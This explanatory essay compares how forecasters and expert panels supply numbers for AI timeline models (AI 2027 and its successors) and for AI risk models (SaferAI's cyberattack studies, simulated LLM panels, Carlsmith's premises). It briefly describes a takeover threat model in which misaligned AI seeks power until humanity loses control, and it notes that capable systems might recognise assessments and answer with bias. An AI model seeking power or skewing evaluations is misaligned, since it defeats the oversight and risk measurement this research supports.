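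On feedback, Lifland thought that an AI system that could finish long, difficult projects with the help of automatic tests would already have most of the skills needed for vaguer work. He estimated that removing repeated scored attempts from RE-Bench would set AI back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because RE-Bench without scoring is still much easier to evaluate than real work, then by 0.1 to 0.5 because closing the earlier gaps would already have produced much of the needed progress. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. Treating the three ranges as independent lognormal 80% intervals gives a median of 4.2 months and an interval of 0.7 to 27, so his final estimate allowed for a somewhat longer delay than his inputs implied.

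FutureSearch doubted that skill at easily checked tasks would transfer so well. Its forecasters pointed out that AI agents consulted RE-Bench's scoring function at least 25 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. They also expected that an AI system in a real company would need to understand what dozens of people want, which often no one has written down. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called this the biggest point of disagreement. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the results, so they can hardly build an AI system that does it much faster.

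Lifland conceded part of this, writing that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. His interval extends to 45 months, well past FutureSearch's median, so he and FutureSearch disagreed more about which outcome was most likely than about which outcomes were possible.

The disagreement over unknown further gaps is harder to assess. Lifland and Jurkovic's only reason was the general one that something unexpected might come up. In the original forecast, FutureSearch's printed reasons for this gap repeat its reasons for the feedback gap word for word. If its forecasters really had the same difficulty in mind both times, they may have counted it twice. Schwarz later gave a different reason, which was that teams of AI agents would have to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and put the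 results together.

For large codebases, Lifland extrapolated from the number of lines of code in METR's tasks. FutureSearch thought that changes to a codebase of 500,000 lines were too different from the benchmark tasks for the extrapolation to be reliable. It also thought that training AI to make such changes might require artificial examples that would take a long time to create.

Lifland's cost estimate relied on data showing that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 50 or more per year. Schwarz expected a factor closer to 10. A thirtyfold reduction takes about 10 months at 50 per year and about 18 months at 10. Lifland later found a mistake in his calculation for this gap and said the corrected version would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years (about 8 or 23 months), depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months is between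 the two corrected figures.

Another problem is that FutureSearch's medians don't match the distributions fitted to its 80% intervals. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, these distributions were lognormal for every gap except the first. FutureSearch's interval for the feedback gap was 1.7 to 58 months, and a lognormal with that interval has a median of 9.9 months, but the table lists 18.3. Over the six gaps, the medians implied by the intervals add up to 46 months and the listed medians to 62. The listed medians may come from combining two people's answers. If the simulation used the intervals as described, it gave FutureSearch an earlier date than the listed medians would have.

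### Credentials instead of weights

The forecast does not average the three individual forecasts or give anyone more weight for past accuracy. Track records affected only who was chosen. The forecast's introduction calls FutureSearch's contributors professional forecasters and links to their biographies.

*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) includes biographies of four forecasters. Tolga Bilge is a superforecaster who works on AI policy, and Sergio Abriola is a mathematician and a top forecaster on Metaculus. The biography of Tom Liptay, FutureSearch's director of forecasting, lists a doctorate in AI and cognitive science, and Finn Hambly's lists theoretical physics and AI alignment research. The biographies give no Brier scores, numbers of resolved questions or results on AI questions. They show that some of the four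 had been accurate on other subjects, which is a reason to ask them, but a modeller could not use the biographies to calculate how much weight to give each forecaster's estimates.

The group also cannot be classed cleanly as either superforecasters or domain experts. Two of its four members have a background in AI or AI alignment, and Bilge specialises in AI policy. Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time at METR, which produced much of the data. The four-to-five-year gap between his median and FutureSearch's is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters and domain experts differ in general.

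A record on earlier questions would also be weak evidence of how well a forecaster can estimate these gaps. The milestones are measurable in principle, but Lifland and Jurkovic note that nobody has built the benchmarks that could test them. The easiest gap to check early is cost, because companies publish prices. The hardest is the one for unknown further gaps, because there is nothing to define a seed question. Lifland's and FutureSearch's estimates for that gap differed by 9 months.

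In April 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, but he published 2030 as his overall view because he suspected the model had undiscovered faults. He later wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth, and used this informal check of his own record as a reason to keep adjusting his models' dates. This is reasonable, but the milestone has not arrived, so he was judging his instinct against his own later opinion.

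### Tournament answers in Cotra's model

Researchers had earlier used superforecasters' numbers in a different kind of model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI developers could afford to train an AI system with an economic impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In her "biological anchors" report, she used the human brain to estimate how much computation this would take, then compared that with the computation developers could afford, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Her median estimate was 2050.

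Some of the model's inputs, such as developers' spending on training, overlap with questions that XPT participants answered in 2022, so the researchers could replace Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' answers and rerun the model. They kept her estimate of how much computation was required, which the XPT had not covered.

Suppose the requirement is a million times the computation available today. Developers will reach it in 12 years if the available computation grows tenfold every two years, or in 24 if it grows tenfold every four. If the requirement is a billion times today's level, they will need 18 or 36 years. The superforecasters' answers affect the estimated growth rate, but the estimated requirement still depends on the comparison with the brain.

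This division of labour has the advantage that forecasters can check their estimates of spending and hardware prices within a few years, and these are closer to the questions on which superforecasters built their records. By contrast, AI 2027's forecasters had to estimate quantities that nobody had measured. But the participants in such a hybrid answered separate questions and might have rejected the model, so its output is not a forecast by any of them. FutureSearch's forecasters knew how their numbers would be used. They could also see the resulting date and disagree with it, and they moved their median from January 2032 to November 2033.

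New input data can change such a model's forecast considerably. Tom Davidson's later model started from the same brain-based estimate and gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project. The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, so a model that used their 2022 answers today would need a similar update.

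The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on computation and the brain have a surprisingly good record, but most of that record cannot be judged yet. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

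### titotal's critique of the structure

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, who works in computational physics, published a long critique of the AI 2027 model. He objected more to the equations connecting the forecasters' parameters than to the parameters themselves. He mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the last.

Lifland gave a 45% chance to this "superexponential" growth and Jurkovic gave it 40%. If it occurred, each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time T and a ratio r between successive doublings, the time needed for n doublings is

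T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

This never exceeds T / (1 − r), however large n becomes. With the median first doubling time of 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite.

The table applies the formula to the simpler version of the model, where Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was 10 working years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. It starts from the 15-minute time horizon of the best AI model in March 2025 and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

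| Growth | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but under superexponential growth this adds only 8 months to the forecast. Changing the shape of the curve while keeping Lifland's threshold changes the forecast by 36 months. Eliciting the threshold carefully would therefore be of limited use to a modeller who had chosen the wrong curve.

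titotal showed how little the starting point mattered too. If the time horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the superexponential curve would still have become infinite on the same date. He also drew several different curves through METR's data that fitted about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleagues argued that how easily the time horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example, but it means that a user cannot safely change one parameter without considering the others.

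They gave two arguments for superexponential growth. First, an AI system that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a trend that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity. Second, very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI system that can do a 1,000-year task probably needs little more to do a 2,000-year one. They now think they should have given this kind of growth a probability above 45%.

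The first argument is about where the curve ends, and it is compatible with many years of steady doubling before then. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and he said the formula was probably too aggressive for shorter tasks. The group accepted that many curves fit the data and that METR's recent results were not strong evidence for the one it chose.

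They also defended making a model at all. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI timelines, even if only that they can ignore the subject. They argued that the realistic alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. That is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't show how much readers should trust this one over the forecasters' direct estimates, and Lifland himself adjusted its median by more than a year.

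### Corrections compared with disagreement

Lifland revised both versions of the model in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change was to include diminishing returns, by assuming that each further improvement takes more research than the last. In the original, if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress stayed twice as fast indefinitely.

titotal's critique then led the authors to an error in the code. They had meant to increase AI's contribution to research speed smoothly from its starting value to its final one. If research is 1.1 times as fast now and will be 8.5 times as fast with superhuman coders, the extra speed rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, on a logarithmic scale, research should be

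1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times as fast

The code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, and calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times as fast

The model therefore greatly overstated how much AI would help before it could automate coding. titotal had noticed a symptom of this when he ran the model backwards and it implied that AI had slowed research a few years earlier.

| Difference or change | Effect on the median |
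|---|---|
| Jurkovic to FutureSearch, benchmarks and gaps | 4 to 5 years |
| Lifland to FutureSearch, benchmarks and gaps | about 37 months |
| May 2025 revision, benchmarks and gaps | 15 months |
| Lifland to Jurkovic, time-horizon version | at most about 7 months |
| May 2025 revision, time-horizon version | 18 months |
| Coding error, time-horizon version | 9 months |

In the time-horizon version, the revision and the bug fix together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This 27-month shift is several times the difference between his median and Jurkovic's, so titotal was right to emphasize structure for this version.

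The choice of forecaster mattered more in the benchmarks-and-gaps version. The May revision moved Lifland's date by less than half the difference between his date and FutureSearch's. Forecasters had to supply more numbers for benchmarks-and-gaps, including some with no data behind them, so their disagreements could affect the result more.

Readers could see from the published table that the forecasters disagreed, but the coding error was hidden because all three forecasts used the same code. Even if the forecasters had agreed on a date, the error would still have made it wrong. Asking more people for parameters does not reveal a mistake in the code that all their forecasts share.

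### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which dropped RE-Bench and the separate gaps. It extrapolates the time horizon to a threshold for the Automated Coder, then forecasts how quickly AI would automate the rest of AI research and surpass human experts. It also treats computing power for experiments as a limit on progress, so faster coding accelerates research less than it did in the earlier model.

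With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The old time-horizon version gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential. AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Source of the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before coding is automated | 2 years |
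| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The second and fourth rows account for three of the five years and are mainly changes to how the model works. The new date was almost the same as FutureSearch's January 2032, but FutureSearch had expected AI to take longer to cross the gaps, whereas the new model mostly reduced how much AI helps with its own development. The agreement is therefore not much evidence that FutureSearch had estimated the gaps correctly.

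The group again published separate forecasts, this time by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. Each chose his own parameters and then adjusted the model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Kokotajlo intuitively expected the milestone within five years. He mostly followed the model anyway, with a median of late 2029, and widened his distribution in both directions. When he replaced superexponential growth with steady doubling and kept his other parameters, the date moved five years later, to 2034. A shorter doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. The shape of the growth curve was still one of the most important choices in the new model.

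The AI Futures Project reported in its quarterly update that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. One reason was a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. Within a year of the original forecast, corrections to the model had pushed the group's dates later, and new data had then moved them earlier again.

### Three routes to the same milestone

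The August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project kept the model but added two ways to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding. Forecasters can still use a time-horizon threshold, or they can now use coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) or the annual revenue of the leading AI company.

The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the point where AI automates coding. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

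log₂(19) × 5 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. The full model gives an uplift of 32 at that point, which would add only about four months to the simple calculation.

The present uplift matters much more. The table shows the wait in months for Kokotajlo's own figure and for the lowest and highest he considered. The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys.

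| Uplift today | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The revenue method relies on a past pattern: revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue is well measured, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers. Forecasters still have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it automated coding. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the median estimates for its future growth were five to seven times a year because growth was expected to slow.

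Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results as a mixture. The weights reflect how much each author trusts a method rather than forecasting scores. Uplift gets the most weight, partly because its growth seems closer to a steady exponential. In August all three methods gave similar dates, so other weights would have produced nearly the same median. The weights would matter a great deal if the dates were very different.

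Kokotajlo took this similarity as a reason for slightly more confidence, saying he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The group acknowledged that its authors might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift parameters. The three methods also share the same assumptions about computing power and about how AI speeds up research. Similar answers from one person using one model are weaker support than agreement among people who worked separately.

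Halstead, Kokotajlo and Lifland still adjusted the model's output. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and reduced its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of how AI 2027's predictions had fared. Lifland again allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes, though less than before.

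The group also agreed on a shared assumption for its forecasts. Some authors had been assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. From August 2026, all of them estimate when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible. Before then, the authors' dates may have differed partly because they interpreted the question differently, a problem that an elicitation procedure is meant to catch before anyone gives a number.

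## AI risk models that run on expert estimates

Models of AI risk also need numbers estimated by judgment, often with even less data to support them. Researchers can track how AI's time horizons grow, but criminals rarely disclose how often their attacks fail. SaferAI, a non-profit that builds quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, has run two studies in which specialists estimated the missing numbers.

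### A pilot with a single probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one step of an attack with an AI model's help. The researchers described the model by the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The specialists considered five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

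The specialists started from a baseline 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied in another study, and estimated how much AI would change it. Most of their final answers for the easiest puzzle were between 25.5% and 30%, so an error in the baseline would probably have carried over into those answers.

Of the twenty people invited to a two-hour online workshop, seven answered every question. They worked in two groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real operations, where many problems are connected. For the fourth puzzle, the final answers were 55% to 60% in the first group and 33% in the second.

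The researchers put people from the same organisation in different groups, so employers' shared views probably don't explain the split. But only three people in one group and two in the other answered for that puzzle, so the split may be due to chance. Either way, someone who had convened only one group would have seen close agreement and could have mistaken it for certainty.

Some of the disagreement came from how the question was posed. Participants asked how strong the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The researchers excluded two people's answers after learning that they had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

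### Fifty estimates from each specialist

In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine types of attack. For each type, the model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using historical data, and had a specialist review every model. They had tested this kind of review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three, according to Murray and colleagues. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

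The next step was to estimate how AI would change each factor. For one of the nine attack types, the researchers approached 43 human specialists and recruited nine. The model for that attack had ten quantities to estimate, because it split the chance of success into steps. Each specialist estimated every quantity for five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates per person. They followed the IDEA protocol and gave reasons for each estimate. To save effort, the researchers skipped any probability that was already at least 85% without AI.

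Superforecasters ran the discussion and questioned the specialists' reasoning, but they supplied none of the 50 estimates. The study therefore relied on their skill in thinking about probabilities, and did not need their accuracy on earlier questions to carry over to cyberattacks. The researchers also gave the specialists forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises.

The method also cleared up an ambiguity in the pilot by defining an AI model's hardest task as one it solves more than nine times in ten. Because the estimates depend on benchmark performance instead of a named AI model, a reader can look up a newer model's results without reconvening the panel, which matters because the study's "current" AI dates from October 2025. However, the specialists still had to judge what solving a puzzle implies about real attacks, the issue that had divided the pilot's two groups.

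### How nine people's answers become one distribution

The computer fits a curve to each specialist's best guess and range. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If a specialist's fitted curve runs from 2 to 20 attempts a year with a most likely value of 5, the mean is 7. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the curve extends further above 5 than below it.

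Each simulation then picks one of the nine specialists at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that person's curves. The result is a linear pool of nine complete models. This avoids the problem in the earlier three-step example, where averaging the experts' estimates at each step produced a chain that neither expert believed. It also keeps the disagreement visible, since a specialist who expects many attackers and heavy damage contributes a group of high outcomes.

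But the simulation draws each of a person's factors separately, so it still misses the correlations within that person's uncertainty. Adding them would be laborious. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, so the specialists would have nearly as many correlations to estimate as they had parameter values.

Each of the nine specialists counts for one-ninth because the researchers had no seed-question scores with which to weight them by track record. Even with equal weights, one extreme estimate can dominate the mean. If eight specialists expect AI to double the damage and the ninth expects it to multiply the damage by 50, the median multiplier is 2 and the mean is 7.3, with most of the mean coming from the ninth specialist.

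The human panel's results were skewed in the same direction. The mean total risk was above the 75th percentile because relatively few very high outcomes pulled it up. A reader who relies on that mean needs to know whose estimates produced those outcomes and why. But the model may also leave out some extreme outcomes, because every fitted curve has an upper limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find rare, very costly attacks hard to estimate and suggest modelling them separately.

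### Were the uncertain specialists the ones who disagreed?

Nobody could check whether the nine specialists' ranges contained the true values, so Murray and colleagues tested whether each specialist gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's mean. They reasoned that people with the same information should be less sure when their colleagues disagree with them.

The rank correlation between the width of a specialist's range and the distance of their answer from the group varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across specialists, with a mean of 0.38. A correlation of 1 would mean that a specialist's widest ranges always went with the answers furthest from the group. Some specialists therefore tended to give wider ranges when they were further from the group, while others hardly did.

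A low correlation is a reason to ask someone about their ranges, but a weak reason to give their estimates less weight. A specialist with evidence the others lack should give a confident estimate far from the group's, and nine people who share a mistake could all have high correlations. The correlation measures how people respond to disagreement, so it cannot replace a calibration score.

The researchers also found two odd sets of answers. One specialist apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value a third as high. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability, which may have reflected a sincere view that AI would make no further difference. Both answers still warrant a follow-up question. A modeller can find such cases before running the simulation, without knowing anyone's track record.

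### Language models in place of specialists

The specialists' work on one attack type took so long that the researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate AI's effect for the other eight. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts answered only once because a second round had made little difference in early tests.

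The researchers also ran the simulated panel on the attack type that the human specialists had considered. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

These gaps compound because the model multiplies its inputs together. If the simulated panel's estimates of two quantities are each 70% lower than the human panel's, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, or about one-eleventh. In the full model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The two panels can therefore agree closely on probabilities and still differ widely on total risk.

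The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did, perhaps because the five descriptions were too similar. Their estimates sometimes fell when the question described a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. The researchers suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each benchmark task was to the attack, or a more accurate ranking of the tasks' difficulty than the official one.

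In the model, current AI reduced the total risk for two of the nine attack types. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found a technical cause. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower a mean.

| Damage per attack | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
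| Without AI | 1 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| With AI | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The most likely damage rises by a quarter, but the mean falls by more than a third because the second range has lost its long upper end. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and have more confidence in comparisons. But the lost upper end is an artefact that can distort comparisons too, since the baseline ranges are more lopsided for some types of attack than for others.

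### *Scalable Delphi*

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Each panel had five language-model experts with different descriptions and another language model as facilitator. Because nobody can observe most risk parameters, the researchers began with numbers they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores.

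Predictions made with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores on three benchmarks. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a rule that predicted the mean of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks became negative. The panels' predictions therefore depended heavily on prior knowledge of the systems, much as a human specialist's would.

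The panels had more trouble estimating uncertainty. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors occurred when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Risk modeling requires this kind of extrapolation, because users of these models want to know what more capable AI would do.

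Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both of SaferAI's elicitations. In the pilot, the two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the group with higher estimates by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. A simulated panel can therefore be close to one human group but far from the other, and no one knows which group was right.

In the main study, both language models gave probabilities close to the human medians. GPT-5.1's estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were also fairly close to the humans' estimates, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave a larger effect from AI than the humans did. SaferAI's simulated panel had given estimates that were too low, so a modeller cannot assume that language models generally give low numbers and adjust for that.

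One large discrepancy came from the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who paid. The question asked about the average payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the experts' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human medians. Repeating the question with a human panel would have required recalling the specialists.

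In the repeat of the pilot, telling the language models to act as five superforecasters instead of five cybersecurity specialists changed the estimates only slightly, by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Telling a model to act as a superforecaster does not give it a superforecaster's record.

In the repeat of the main study, different experts simulated by one language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. Agreement among five experts simulated by one model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models, because discussion makes a single model's experts look more certain than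 they should.

A similar pattern appeared outside AI when two language models stood in for the experts in a repeat of a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the human specialists. Adding observations published after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. An analyst can easily update a simulated panel this way, but the new estimates were even further below the human ones.

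### Does a forecasting record carry over to risk parameters?

Language models have a better record on questions that resolve. Lorenz and Fritz cite earlier research in which the models came close to the accuracy of human crowds. Superforecasters still led in October 2025 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters. Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model. Newer AI models may have closed that gap.

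However, a good score on such questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate the inputs to a risk model. Lorenz and Fritz explain that researchers can compare a forecast of an event with what happens, whereas a risk parameter is usually a rate under stated assumptions. For example, a parameter might be the chance that attackers of a given skill succeed against a given defence. One successful attack is consistent with a rate of 10% or 90%, and real attackers and defences will rarely match the assumptions. Jackson and colleagues add that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

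Modellers can check consistency more easily than accuracy. SaferAI asked its simulated experts for the same estimates using two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and the answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But an estimator that always gave the same wrong answer would show no difference at all. Murray and colleagues propose the stronger test of publishing predictions before a controlled trial that compares people working with and without AI. Such a trial would provide seed questions close to the parameters, for both human and simulated experts.

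Circularity is also a risk when language models help to estimate how dangerous language models are. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in an assessment and give biased answers. Human specialists can be biased too, but their biases are less likely to come from the system under assessment.

### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six premises

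The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used a similar chain of probabilities for a much larger risk. In a 2021 report, he asked how likely power-seeking AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
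| Developers will be able to build AI capable of planning and acting strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
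| That loss of control will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In 2023 he published superforecasters' estimates for the same premises, collected by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project. The superforecasters' overall estimate of the risk was lower than his.

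Multiplying many probabilities together can turn modest disagreements into a large one. Lowering each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a fifth reduces the result from 5% to 1.3%. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall gap whether two forecasters disagree slightly about every premise or completely about one, which is a good reason to publish the estimates for each premise.

The superforecasters' records are also more relevant to some premises than to others. The question of whether companies will have reasons to use a profitable technology is somewhat like questions about economics and politics, but the question of how hard it will be to align AI systems more capable than any that now exist is much less like them.

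Critics of such chains object that multiplication can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps with a 90% chance each give a combined probability of 53%, and people may be reluctant to go above 90% even for steps that are nearly certain. A catastrophe could also happen in a way that bypasses one of the premises. But someone who estimates the total probability directly may overlook a necessary step. Comparing the product with a direct estimate, as SaferAI could do with its specialists, would at least show when the two conflict.

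### How Froolow reached a lower figure

In "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), Froolow used Carlsmith's premises but took the probabilities from a survey of people interested in AI risk. He treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about each premise, then repeatedly drew a value for each at random and multiplied them to get a distribution for the total risk. Many draws included at least one low probability, which made the product small. His headline estimate was about 1.6%, and he argued that the risk is probably low, with some chance that it is much higher.

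That headline figure depends on how Froolow summarised the distribution. Suppose a simulation produces three equally likely values for the risk: 20%, 2% and 0.2%. Their arithmetic mean is 7.4%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 2.1%. He used a geometric average, which gives very low values more influence. SaferAI's mean, by contrast, depends heavily on the specialists with the highest estimates.

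As with the pooling rules discussed earlier, the arithmetic mean is suitable when only one of several rival values is right, and the geometric mean is easier to defend when the estimates are noisy but based on the same evidence.

Drawing each premise separately also mixes different people's answers and loses any correlation between them. SaferAI's rule of taking every factor from one person would preserve that correlation.

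Differences between respondents also probably do not represent differences between possible worlds. A respondent who gives the third premise 40% may be unsure whether alignment is easy or hard, and have averaged over the two possibilities. Another respondent's 10% is a different judgement about the same question, and neither number measures how dangerous a particular world is. Froolow's approach would make more sense if respondents first estimated the chance that alignment is hard, then estimated the risk if it is hard and the risk if it is easy.

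### A conditional forecast that was overtaken

In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological risk, superforecasters and experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain capabilities. The median expert estimated 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

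Most of the experts did not expect an AI model to match the virologists until after 2030. By the time the institute published the study, further testing indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already matched them.

By the experts' own reasoning, a modeller who had combined their forecast of AI progress with their conditional risk estimates would have underestimated the risk. With a 10% chance that AI already had the capability, the annual risk would be 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.42%, but it rises to 1.5% if AI certainly has the capability. Because the experts gave the conditional estimate separately, the modeller can replace the mistaken forecast and keep the risk estimates.

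It is less clear whether the 1.5% should stay the same. Experts who expected AI to take many more years to pass the test may have imagined a more capable system than the one that passed it. In that case, their conditional estimate is too high for the real system. But experts who were wrong about the speed of AI progress may still be right about how much such a system would help someone cause an epidemic. The modeller should ask the same people again, now that they can examine a system that meets the condition.

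### Generalists on technical parameters

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should supply the numbers for AI risk models. The specialists considered domain experts the most valid source, but an expert needs to understand both AI and the area where it might do harm, and few people do. SaferAI's difficulty in recruiting nine people from 43 is consistent with this. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice.

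Some participants thought that well-calibrated generalists, including superforecasters, could compete with specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted this would extend to new and highly technical subjects. One open question, according to Jackson and colleagues, is whether superforecasters can usefully estimate the chance that an AI capability gives an attacker real help with a specific step in an attack.

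None of SaferAI's studies shows whether superforecasters can estimate the effect of AI as well as specialists, because the two groups did not estimate it side by side. Researchers could give both groups the same briefing before a controlled trial of AI assistance, collect their predictions separately and score them against the results. If the superforecasters did as well as the specialists, modellers could ask them for similar parameters and save the scarce specialists for questions that no trial can cover.
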